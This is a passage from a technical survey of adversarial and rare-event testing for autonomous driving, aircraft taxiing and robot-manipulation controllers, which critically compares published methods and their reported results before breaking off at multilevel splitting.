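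The comparison with manual testing favours adversarial testing less than it appears to. At five minutes per run, the imitation-learned network first collided after an average of 20 to 86 hours of simulated driving, depending on the speed range. Ten hours of adversarial testing would therefore usually have found no collisions either. Kuutti and colleagues did not run manual or random tests for as long as the adversarial ones, so it isn't clear how much sooner the adversary found its first collision. Its advantage is clearer later in training. When the lead car drove at 12 to 30 metres per second, almost a third of all runs ended in a collision.

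The crashes exposed a flaw in the imitation-learned network. Whenever the headway is above 2 seconds, the network accelerates to close the gap, even if the lead car is braking. Suppose the follower drives at 28 metres per second, 60 metres behind a lead car that has slowed to 20 metres per second and is still braking. The headway is 2.1 seconds, so the network speeds up, although the gap is shrinking by 8 metres every second.

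Each adversary settled on one way to exploit this. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was close and accelerating hard, then braked as hard as it could. Another got the follower down to a low speed, accelerated to the maximum, waited for the follower to catch up and then braked. Kuutti and colleagues recommend training several adversaries to find different kinds of crash. Here, both kinds have the same cause, so an engineer would need to fix only one fault.

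### The argument over blame

Kuutti and colleagues criticise adaptive stress testing for finding collisions that are mostly the pedestrian's fault. They also object that it alters the controller's observations and that Koren and colleagues tested it only on a simple rule-based driver.

They make a good case that the follower was to blame for the crashes in their own tests. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the lead car brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it slows to 17 metres per second. On the slipperiest road in the tests, the follower could brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared. Even if it waited a second before braking, the gap would shrink by only about 21 metres. A network that kept its 2-second headway and braked when the lead car did would have plenty of room.

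Kuutti and colleagues' criticism of adaptive stress testing was already partly out of date when they published it in 2020. Koren and colleagues had blamed the pedestrian in two of their three scenarios and proposed counting only the collisions for which the car was responsible. Corso, Du and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding rules of responsibility to the reward, but Kuutti and colleagues do not cite that work. The method is also not limited to rule-based drivers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* describes testing a neural network that balances a pole on a cart while the adversary pushes the cart.

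The objection to altered observations is stronger, although a car with real sensors does have to cope with measurement errors. A tester could check whether the errors were necessary for the crash by rerunning the same sequence without them.

Limits on behaviour and probability terms also solve different problems. Kuutti and colleagues' limits rule out impossible or absurd acceleration at any one moment, but they allow a driver to alternate between motorway speed and much slower driving for five minutes. A probability term would penalise that sequence if its model of drivers assigned it a low probability. It would not determine who was to blame, since a pedestrian's careless step into the road may be likely and still be the pedestrian's fault.

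### When the adversary repeats itself

Once an adversary has found one reliable way to cause a crash, the standard reward gives it little incentive to look for another. A different kind of crash earns nothing extra, and it earns less if it is less probable. Corso, Du and colleagues demonstrated this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They had the adversary find 25 failures, which included coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or another car. A pedestrian caused all 25. Typically, the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

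They then changed the reward for a failure from zero to an amount that grows with its difference from earlier failures. To compare two paths, their method divides each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of every segment and averages the distances between matching centres. With the same number of search iterations, the results changed as follows:

| Kind of failure | Standard reward | Reward for different paths |
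|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving rules. The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, because a path can be new even when the car is not at fault. The added reward also weakens the preference for likely failures, since an adversary can gain more from an unusual path than it loses from improbable disturbances.

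*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) tries to sample from all failures in proportion to their probability, so that common kinds of failure appear often and rarer ones still appear sometimes. In state s, its adversary chooses disturbance x with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s)

Here p(x | s) is the disturbance's ordinary probability, s′ is the state it leads to, and P_fail is the probability that a run from a given state will end in failure. Suppose another driver brakes hard 1 percent of the time, and the probability of a crash is 20 percent when that happens and 0.1 percent otherwise. The overall crash probability is then about 0.3 percent. Hard braking accounts for about 67 percent of that, so the adversary makes the driver brake hard about 67 percent of the time.

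The hard part is estimating P_fail for every state. The method starts from failures and works backwards to the states that could have led to them. This is feasible for two cars, but the number of states grows too quickly with more cars. For a scene with five cars, the method calculates P_fail for the tested car paired with each of the others, and a neural network learns how to combine the results. In one failure, an approaching car signals a turn but continues straight, and the tested car pulls out in front of it.

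The method found more failures than three sampling methods did in both the two-car and five-car scenes. To keep the five-car scene manageable, it allows only one other driver to act unusually at each step, so it cannot find a crash that needs two drivers to act unusually at once. The tested car follows hand-written rules, and the disturbance probabilities are rough assumptions made without traffic data.

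### Several requirements at once

Different failures may also violate different requirements, such as keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic lights. Running a separate search for each requirement wastes time on any that the controller never violates. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) propose MORLOT, a method that searches for violations of all requirements together.

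MORLOT changes the surroundings during a run, for example the weather or the behaviour of other vehicles. It chooses these changes using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each change in each situation. At each step, it favours changes that push the run towards violating whichever requirement is closest to being violated. Once it has found a violation of one requirement, it searches for violations of the others.

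Ul Haq and colleagues tested MORLOT on Transfuser, an end-to-end driving network that was then the highest-ranked public entry on CARLA's leaderboard. They report that, in more than 600 hours of computing, MORLOT found violations more effectively and more quickly than random search and two evolutionary methods designed for several objectives. Giamattei and colleagues repeated this study, removed a confounding factor that came from how collisions were measured, and found no advantage over random testing.

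Giamattei and colleagues then investigated why reinforcement learning had done so poorly. Parts of the reward may have given the adversary conflicting or useless feedback. The Q-learning table may also have contributed, because it requires the tester to divide continuous quantities into a limited number of categories. If one category covers every distance from 0 to 10 metres, for example, the adversary cannot distinguish a near-collision from a comfortable gap. Their result concerns one method and does not rule out a benefit from adversaries that use neural networks. However, it shows that claiming a benefit for any of these methods requires a comparison with random testing that measures crashes in the same way.

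### Adversaries against an end-to-end driver

In a study that appeared in print in February 2025, Cai and colleagues combine responsibility and variety in one reward. They train 100 adversaries in sequence for each task and keep a library of at most 15 crash scenarios. They add each trained adversary's scenario to the library and, if the library then exceeds its limit, remove the scenario that differs least from the others. The next adversary gets a higher reward for a crash that differs from those in the library.

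They measure the difference with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to find their best match. This avoids treating two similar manoeuvres as different just because one is slower, although the measure also includes speed. The adversary controls either an oncoming vehicle while the tested car turns left or a pedestrian at a crossing. Interfuser, the end-to-end system they tested, ranked second on CARLA's leaderboard at the time. It plans a path that a conventional controller follows. The hand-written driver was CARLA's built-in one, which receives exact positions.

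The average difference between scenarios was 29 to 356 percent higher with Cai and colleagues' method than with the other adversarial methods they tried. This is partly by design, because the adversaries earned reward for increasing the same measure. Cai and colleagues also measured how evenly the paths covered different positions and speeds, which was not part of the reward. Their method generally did better on this too, except on speed in Interfuser's left turns, where a method that alters existing paths did slightly better.

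Tests with parts of the method removed suggest a trade-off between variety and the number of crashes for which the tested car was to blame. The responsibility term alone raised that number, and adding the reward for variety reduced it slightly. Most of the gain in variety came from the library.

In one left turn, Interfuser accelerated at full throttle towards an oncoming vehicle that had already begun to swerve out of its way. It braked fully only when the vehicle was on its planned path, but at 8.7 metres per second it could not stop in time. Cai and colleagues conclude that Interfuser does not anticipate what other vehicles will do. They attribute the left-turn crashes of CARLA's built-in driver, which did not brake at all before colliding, to the same weakness.

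Each task needs its own adversaries, because an adversary trained for left turns cannot be reused at a pedestrian crossing. Cai and colleagues also found it hard to train several adversarial road users at once with limits on their behaviour. Their tests therefore leave out crashes that need two other drivers to act together, such as one blocking the tested car's escape route while another brakes in front of it.

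## Testing controllers that act on camera images

The searches described so far change numbers such as speeds, distances and accelerations. A controller that steers from camera images receives far more numbers as input. The taxiing Cessna's wing camera produces colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, each made up of 216,000 numbers, and 128 remain even after the software shrinks the image.

Random changes to so many numbers have little effect because they mostly cancel out. If a network responded equally and linearly to each of 128 pixels, changing every pixel by one unit in whichever direction turns the rudder left would have a total effect of 128. Changing each pixel by one unit in a random direction would typically have a total effect of about √128, or 11. The best of 5,000 random attempts would reach about 42, a third of the maximum. With 216,000 numbers, the best of 5,000 would reach less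 than 1 percent of the maximum.

Most pixel changes also look like television static, which neither weather nor traffic produces, so a crash they cause gives engineers little to fix. Testers therefore search a much smaller set of changes, preferably ones that could happen in front of a real camera.

### One number per image

Julian and colleagues first tested their taxiing network without disturbances, running 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and about a metre away at worst. None of the 400 runs failed, but by the 3/n rule this only shows that the failure rate is below 0.75 percent.

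Adaptive stress testing then searched for likely ways the aircraft could end up more than 10 metres from the centreline. For each image, the adversary chooses one signed number, δ. Its sign sets which way to push the rudder, and its size limits how much any pixel may change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The verification tool Marabou then computes the pixel changes.

Marabou uses the network's weights, so the method is only partly black-box. Julian and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't use them. At each step, it draws 5,000 random disturbances and keeps the one that changes the rudder most, which takes about as long as running Marabou. With disturbances limited to 0.035, the random ones never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline, while Marabou's drove it off the taxiway. A tester without the weights could easily have concluded that the network was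 safe at that limit.

The table gives results for Monte Carlo tree search. With two choices per step, the adversary can only apply the full limit in one direction or the other:

| Choices per step | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | no failure found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −126 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −148 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −216 |
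| 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −214 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −250 |

The log-likelihoods assume that δ follows a bell curve centred on zero, so large disturbances are less likely than small ones. The published totals are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01, in which case each step contributes −4.8 at a limit of 0.028 and −8.9 at a limit of 0.040. The total is still higher at 0.040 because the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 11 steps instead of 26. At 0.035, each step contributes −7.0 and the aircraft takes 21 steps to leave the taxiway, so this failure is the least likely of the three.

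The ranking of sequences of different lengths can depend on the unit of measurement, because their totals are probability densities. The published comparisons measure δ in standard deviations, which are the more natural unit here. With δ in units of brightness, the 26-step sequence would score about −6 and the 11-step sequence about −47, which reverses their order. A more serious limitation is that the likelihood depends only on the size of the largest pixel change. Marabou's worst-case pattern therefore gets the same likelihood as random static of the same size, although a real camera would almost never produce that pattern by chance.

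Tree search found less likely failures when the adversary had more choices. The extra choices are weaker disturbances, which are more likely at each step but seldom push the aircraft off the taxiway. Tree search spends part of its effort on them and returns longer sequences. The adversary could still choose the full limit in both directions, so the 21-step failure with a score of −148 was available every time, but the search missed it. The lower scores are therefore due to the search and are not evidence that the controller is robust. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each choice, scored −167 with six choices, better than tree search, but took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 for tree search.

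With disturbances limited to 0.040, the adversary only had to push the aircraft left at every step. At 0.035 that was no longer enough, so it first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. Julian and colleagues noticed in the images from this run that the disturbances darkened the thin lines along the taxiway's edges. The largest rudder changes came as the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap between dashes mattered, they repeated the adversary's strategy from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes.

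An engineer could work on this specific weakness. It is less clear what would trigger it on a real taxiway, because the disturbances apply to the shrunken image. Each pixel in that image averages the 16 brightest pixels in a block of 256, so many different scenes could change it in the same way. Julian and colleagues suggest skid marks and puddles as more realistic disturbances but leave them to future work.

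### Editing the weather and the scenery

Another way to shrink the search is to allow only image edits that resemble real conditions. *DeepTest* did this with rain and blur in 2017. A year later, *DeepRoad* used a generative network to turn sunny images into foggy or snowy ones. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states that this approach requires a collection of training images for each new condition and tests the controller offline.

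Baresi and colleagues avoid both limits. They use ready-made diffusion models, which can edit an image to match a written description, and run the controller in closed loop. Their software intercepts each image from the simulated camera, edits it and passes it to the controller. The simulator then applies the controller's steering to the car on the original road, so the edits do not affect the car's physics.

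The study compared three kinds of image editing. Instruction editing alters the whole image to follow an instruction such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting leaves the road untouched and repaints everything else, using the simulator's record of which pixels show road. Refined inpainting adds a step that reworks the whole image, guided by the outlines in the original, so that the road blends in with its new surroundings.

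Diffusion models are too slow to edit camera images during a test, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and successive images can look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's edits. Each network takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthens a 16-minute test by only about 2 percent.

An edit can also bend or widen the road, which would change the correct steering. To catch this, another network marks the road in the original and the edited image, and the software rejects the edit if the two shapes score below 0.9 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected about 48 percent of the images from instruction editing, 12 percent from refined inpainting and less than 1 percent from plain inpainting.

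Baresi and colleagues asked people to judge 108 pairs of images, and at least two-thirds of the judges agreed on 87 of them. In 3 of the 87, the software had accepted an edit that the judges thought changed the road. The paper describes this as 3 percent, but the software accepted only 51 of the 87 edits, so about 6 percent of the edits it accepted were wrong. Those 3 were also 13 percent of the 23 edits that the judges considered wrong.

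The main experiment tested four lane-keeping networks under nine conditions with each kind of editing. The 108 runs produced 600 failures, counting both collisions and departures from the lane:

| Editing method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
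| Refined inpainting | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Baresi and colleagues report that their method found 20 times more failures than the simulator's own weather and times of day, which produced 31. They do not give the number of runs behind the 31, so the edited tests may have found more failures partly because they involved more driving.

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which produced the images that people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may itself have misled the controllers. Even when this method produced sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, which most resembled the training images, the controllers failed 35 times in 12 runs. As a control, running the images through the editor without asking for any change would show how many failures come from the editing itself. The failures from refined inpainting are better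 evidence that the controllers have a problem with darkness or dust, because people rated those images the most realistic.

Baresi and colleagues also tested Interfuser on ten routes in CARLA. It ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles when the camera images were edited, and did neither with the original images. The edited tests covered nine conditions and the original test only one, so the 25 offences come to about three per condition if each had the same number of runs. The check on edits also covered traffic lights, but it compares outlines, so it could accept a light whose red had faded. Some of the offences may therefore be reasonable responses to a light that no longer looked red.

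### Edits that should change the driving

Tests that expect steering to stay the same after an image is edited work only if the edit does not call for different driving. Baresi and colleagues left out snow because a slippery road may require a different steering angle. But *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) adds snow to images from a simulator and treats a large change in the controller's output as a warning of a crash.

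Their snow test flagged 141 of 196 crashes, about three times as many as *DeepRoad*, and 66 percent of its warnings were correct, compared with 15 percent for *DeepRoad*. Most of this difference in precision comes from the number of cases without a crash, which was 480 for the snow test and 3,901 for *DeepRoad*. The snow test raised a false alarm in 15 percent of its 480 cases. At that rate, 3,901 cases would produce about 585 false alarms, and only 19 percent of its warnings would be correct.

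A controller that ignores its camera will pass any test that expects its driving to stay the same. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds image edits that should change the controller's behavior. Language models turn official traffic rules from Germany and California into testable relations. For example, if a car is approaching an intersection and the editor adds a red light, the car should slow down. Because language models can misstate a rule, three of them each write a relation, and the software uses a set of yes-or-no questions to select the one that best agrees with the rule.

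A model that can interpret images then describes a recorded driving scene, so that the software doesn't apply a school-zone rule to a motorway. An image editor adds the sign, light or pedestrian, and a video generator extends the result into a short sequence. Liang and colleagues report up to 20.55 percent more violations than with the comparison methods, one of which used nine expert-written relations.

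Each of the 384 recorded cases contains ten images covering one second. A controller that waits two seconds and then brakes gently could fail this test and still stop before the line. The test is also offline, so it can show that a controller failed to react but not whether that failure would have led to a crash.

### Bending the object in the gripper

An object's shape can matter as much to a robot arm as the lighting. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for small changes of shape that make a controller fail. They represent the object as a mesh of triangles and choose a few points to move and a few to hold still. Software then deforms the rest of the surface smoothly, so that an object such as a bottle stays recognizable.

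The search starts with randomly deformed objects and runs the controller on each one in simulation. It keeps the objects on which the controller succeeds least often, copies them and moves a random selection of their points a little further. The search doesn't need the controller's gradients or weights. A person can choose the movable points, or a vision-language model can propose them based on views of the object from several sides.

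Goel and colleagues tested a network that proposes grasps for 22 household objects, a controller that opens drawers and two that insert a plug into a socket. None of them works from ordinary camera images. The grasping network and one of the plug controllers receive points in three-dimensional space, and the others receive readings such as positions. The method would work in the same way with a camera, because the search uses only the success rate. The table shows how far that rate fell, as a percentage of its original value:

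| Task | Points chosen by a vision-language model | Points chosen by a person | Small changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, using readings | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, using 3D points | 78% | 72% | 43% |

These falls are relative, so a 76 percent fall would take a controller's success rate from 80 percent to about 19 percent. The last column comes from searches that limited the average distance the points could move. These searches used points chosen by the model for grasping and by a person for the other tasks.

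In the grasping test, the success rate fell by 63 percent even when Goel and colleagues chose the movable points at random from a list of candidates and moved them without any search. It fell by 76 percent when they added both the vision-language model and the search. The network is therefore sensitive to changes of shape in general, and a tester with limited resources could detect much of this sensitivity without an elaborate search.

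A badly deformed plug might not fit the socket, in which case no controller could succeed. Goel and colleagues printed two of the plugs found by the search and tried each 40 times on a real arm. The controller inserted the original plug in 90 percent of attempts and the altered ones in 22.5 and 55 percent. Retrained controllers succeeded with the altered plugs in 90 and 82.5 percent of attempts, so both could still be inserted. On another arm, changing the shape of a mustard bottle lowered grasping success from 80 to 30 percent, and changing a screwdriver lowered it from 90 to 35 percent. Each of these grasping figures comes from only 20 attempts, and no second controller was tested to show that the new shapes could still be grasped.

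### Do different networks share the same weakness?

A tester without access to a controller's weights might be able to prepare a test on a different network and reuse it on the controller. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Patch*, using objects whose surface pattern draws a robot away from its target. The robot's camera is on its wrist, so the object has to remain misleading as the arm moves closer and the view changes. They used one network's weights to create the pattern, then showed the same object to three networks with different structures.

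The original network missed its target in 81 percent of runs, and the other three missed in 70 to 78 percent. Some of these misses could be ordinary failures, but the other three also sent the robot to the misleading object in 57 to 71 percent of runs, which ordinary failures would rarely do. The weakness therefore does not depend on the exact weights of one network. All four networks performed the same task, so the result is weaker evidence about controllers with different tasks or training. It suggests that failures found on a network with known weights are worth trying in black-box tests of other networks.

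### Moved cameras and ignored instructions

A vision-language-action model is a single network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs arm movements. These models often complete more than 90 percent of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats these tasks while varying seven things: the objects, lighting, camera, instruction, background, image noise and the arm's starting position. An earlier tool, *VLATest*, varies the first four in a different simulator.

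The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models, followed by the average for all ten:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Different arm start | Reworded instruction | Different lighting | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
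| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Average of ten models | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 |

Moving the camera hurt performance most on average. The tests moved only the camera that overlooks the scene, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a second camera on its wrist. Some changes doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The averages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because they depend on how large the tester makes each change and there is no base distribution for how often a robot's camera would move that far.

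Several models' performance hardly changed when extra objects appeared on the table, but dropped a lot when the target object was moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually is.

Rewording the instruction seemed to do relatively little harm. To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well on one of the four groups of tasks, and got much worse only on the group with long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object. Rewording had little effect largely because the models were ignoring the instruction. A driving policy that ignores its camera images could similarly pass a test that expects unchanged steering.

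They also combined changes in pairs on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each combination. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be

s(both) = s(first) × s(second) / s(neither)

The first round of tests gave rates of 85.8 percent under different lighting and 76.7 percent with image noise, from which the formula predicts about 68 percent for the two together. The measured results were consistently lower than they would be if the effects were independent. Testing one change at a time therefore makes a model look safer than it would be when changes occur together, such as dim light and a dirty lens.

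Newer designs have fixed some but not all of these weaknesses. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model, w²VLA, in which a planner interprets the instruction before a separate part moves the arm. It succeeded in 88.6 percent of the original tasks and did just as well with reworded instructions. Different lighting lowered its success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but moving the camera lowered it to 9.8 percent. Errors can also occur after the network has chosen an action. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that small deviations in movement, from a badly calibrated motor or a delayed command, can make such models fail.

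*Colosseum V2* (2026), which tests models under 19 kinds of change, checks whether a model uses its instruction. It rewords the instruction, swaps it for one from another task, replaces it with random words or removes it. A model that completes the original task equally often in all four conditions is not using the instruction.

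## Estimating how often a controller fails

A search for failures deliberately runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in ordinary driving, so the share of its runs that end in a crash is not the controller's failure rate. Naive Monte Carlo does estimate that rate, but it needs millions of runs when the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000. Rare-event methods also oversample dangerous scenarios, but then correct the failure count for the oversampling.

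### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a second distribution, the proposal q, which favours dangerous ones. If q produces a scenario 50 times as often as the base distribution p does, a failure in that scenario counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. For n runs, the estimated failure rate is

P = (1/n) × [w(x₁)c(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ)], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is the weight of scenario x.

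Suppose a racing controller drives on randomly generated tracks, and 1 percent of them have very sharp bends. It crashes on one in ten of the sharp tracks and never on the others, so its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A tester who knows which tracks are sharp could choose them for half of all runs:

| | Naive Monte Carlo | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
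| Runs on sharp tracks | 10 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 |
| Expected estimate | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001 |
| Relative error (one standard deviation) | 100% | 14% |

Naive Monte Carlo and importance sampling both give the correct failure rate on average, but importance sampling produces 50 times as many failures. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 53,000 runs to reach the same 14 percent error.

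The average estimate stays correct for any proposal that gives some probability to every scenario in which the controller can fail, but a single test can be far off if the proposal samples some of them too rarely. Suppose the controller also crashes on 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary tracks, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.002. There is a 61 percent chance that the 500 runs on ordinary tracks produce no crash, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. Each crash on these tracks has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and adds about 0.002 to the estimate. Most such tests therefore underestimate the failure rate, and a few greatly overestimate it.

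*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes the ideal proposal when the scenario determines everything that happens in a run. This proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to their ordinary probability. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. Building the ideal proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, but practical methods try to approximate the proposal.

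If chance also affects the run, the ideal proposal is less extreme. Uesato and colleagues prove that it multiplies each scenario's ordinary probability by the square root of its failure probability. A track with a 36 percent chance of a crash should therefore get three times as large a boost as one with a 4 percent chance, even though a crash is nine times as likely.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

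In the worked case, the tester knew which tracks were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict this. To give it enough examples of failure, they used results logged earlier in the controller's training, when the controller was weaker.

The tests covered five driving controllers in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Each controller receives 15 numbers about the car's position, its speed and the track around it, rather than camera images. Any collision with a wall counts as a failure. The predictor takes 12 numbers that describe the track's shape and one that shows how far the controller's training had progressed, and returns a probability of failure. Training the predictor on the last 150,000 runs from the controller's training took less than five minutes.

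To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 random tracks, runs the controller only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the controller crashes. The table shows how many runs this took on average for the median controller, with the range across five controllers in brackets. It includes the simulated humanoids from the same study:

| Controller | Random testing | With the predictor |
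|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the median driving controller, the time to find a crash fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, or to about 6 minutes if the time spent training the predictor is included.

A simpler way to use the training logs is to rerun the starts that led to failures during training. This often beat random testing on the humanoids, although one humanoid had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed on others. It did not work for driving. Uesato and colleagues had trained the driving controllers on tracks with unusually sharp turns to make them safer, so fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the test, and none of those led to a crash.

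To estimate the failure rate, the method draws a track at random and runs the controller on it with a probability equal to the square root of the track's predicted failure probability. Otherwise, it discards the track. It then weights each crash to correct for this selection. The method needed 750 driving runs to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the failure rate within a factor of three of its true value, compared with 11,000 for naive Monte Carlo. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

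A factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimate of a true rate of 1 in 2,000 could fall anywhere between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 667. The saving is also smaller than in the search, about 15-fold instead of 200-fold for driving, because a search needs only one failure while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

The method assumes that early and final versions of the controller fail in similar ways. If the predictor overestimates every probability by the same factor, the weights cancel out the error. But if early versions crashed on sharp bends, and the final version handles those but crashes on long straights, the predictor would direct testing away from the straights. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their results support the assumption for these two tasks, because their estimates approached reference rates from millions of random runs.

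As a safeguard, they suggest running naive Monte Carlo alongside the weighted method and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but it offers little protection for a very reliable controller, because naive Monte Carlo will probably find no failures. The weighted method doesn't need the controller's weights, but it needs its training logs, which an outside tester would rarely have.

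*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) also trains a network to recognise dangerous cases, but uses it to find the most probable points in the region that the network marks as dangerous, then draws new samples from a bell curve around each one. A second version of the method gives an upper bound on the failure rate by counting every sample that the network marks as dangerous, whether or not it leads to a failure, and drawing the boundary of the dangerous region cautiously. The bound is valid only if making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe.

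The first test used a simple driving controller, with one car cutting in ahead and another following closely behind. The ordinary version needed 2.4 times fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo. The upper bound needed 13 times fewer, but was over five times the true rate. The second test used a neural network that classifies traffic signs, which is a component rather than a controller. With noise added to the images, the ordinary version needed 43 times fewer samples and the upper bound 154 times fewer, but the bound was 14 times too high. The traffic-sign comparisons are shaky because naive Monte Carlo had found only one error in 100,000 images, too few for a reliable reference rate.

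### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method needs no training logs. It chooses a proposal from a family, such as bell curves with different averages, and improves the choice in rounds. Suppose each scenario is defined by the speed of the car behind, which averages 20 metres per second in ordinary traffic. The method runs 1,000 scenarios and picks the ten with the lowest safety measure. If the car behind averaged 24 metres per second in those ten, the method shifts its bell curve towards 24 and runs another 1,000. From the second round on, it weights each scenario by p/q when computing this average, so that the proposal favours failures that are likely in ordinary traffic. After the last round, the tester draws new scenarios from the final proposal and computes the weighted estimate.

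O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a simulation of six vehicles on a stretch of California motorway. They measured safety by the smallest time to collision in a run. They tested two controllers, one that relied mainly on a laser scanner and an end-to-end network that received both camera images and laser readings. To model human drivers, they trained several networks to imitate vehicles in recorded traffic from the same road. A scenario contained about 500 numbers, 404 of which were weights in the network that drove the other vehicles.

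For the camera-based controller, the final proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as the base distribution. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors. Each estimate comes from 50,000 runs:

| Time to collision below | Naive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
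| 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The cross-entropy method has the smaller standard error for the three rarest events, but not at 0.25 seconds. Its estimates are lower in every row, and at 0.24 seconds the difference is about two and a half times the combined standard error. These differences could be due to chance, especially since all four rows use the same runs. But a proposal that undersamples one kind of failure would also tend to give low estimates, as in the worked case, and the standard error would not reveal the undersampling.

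The table leaves out the runs used to find the proposal. For the camera-based controller, these were 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and counting them would not change the comparison much. For the laser-based controller, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, then compared 100,000 cross-entropy runs with 100,000 naive ones. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error at every threshold they report. But they used this controller to tune the method, and found that much smaller rounds also worked for the camera-based one.

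The final proposal also shows which conditions the method treated as dangerous. It boxed in the controller's car with other vehicles and made the ones behind it about 20 percent faster. Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its front or rear.

### Multilevel splitting

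Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones. For example, a failure rate of 0.00001 is the product of five probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to measure.

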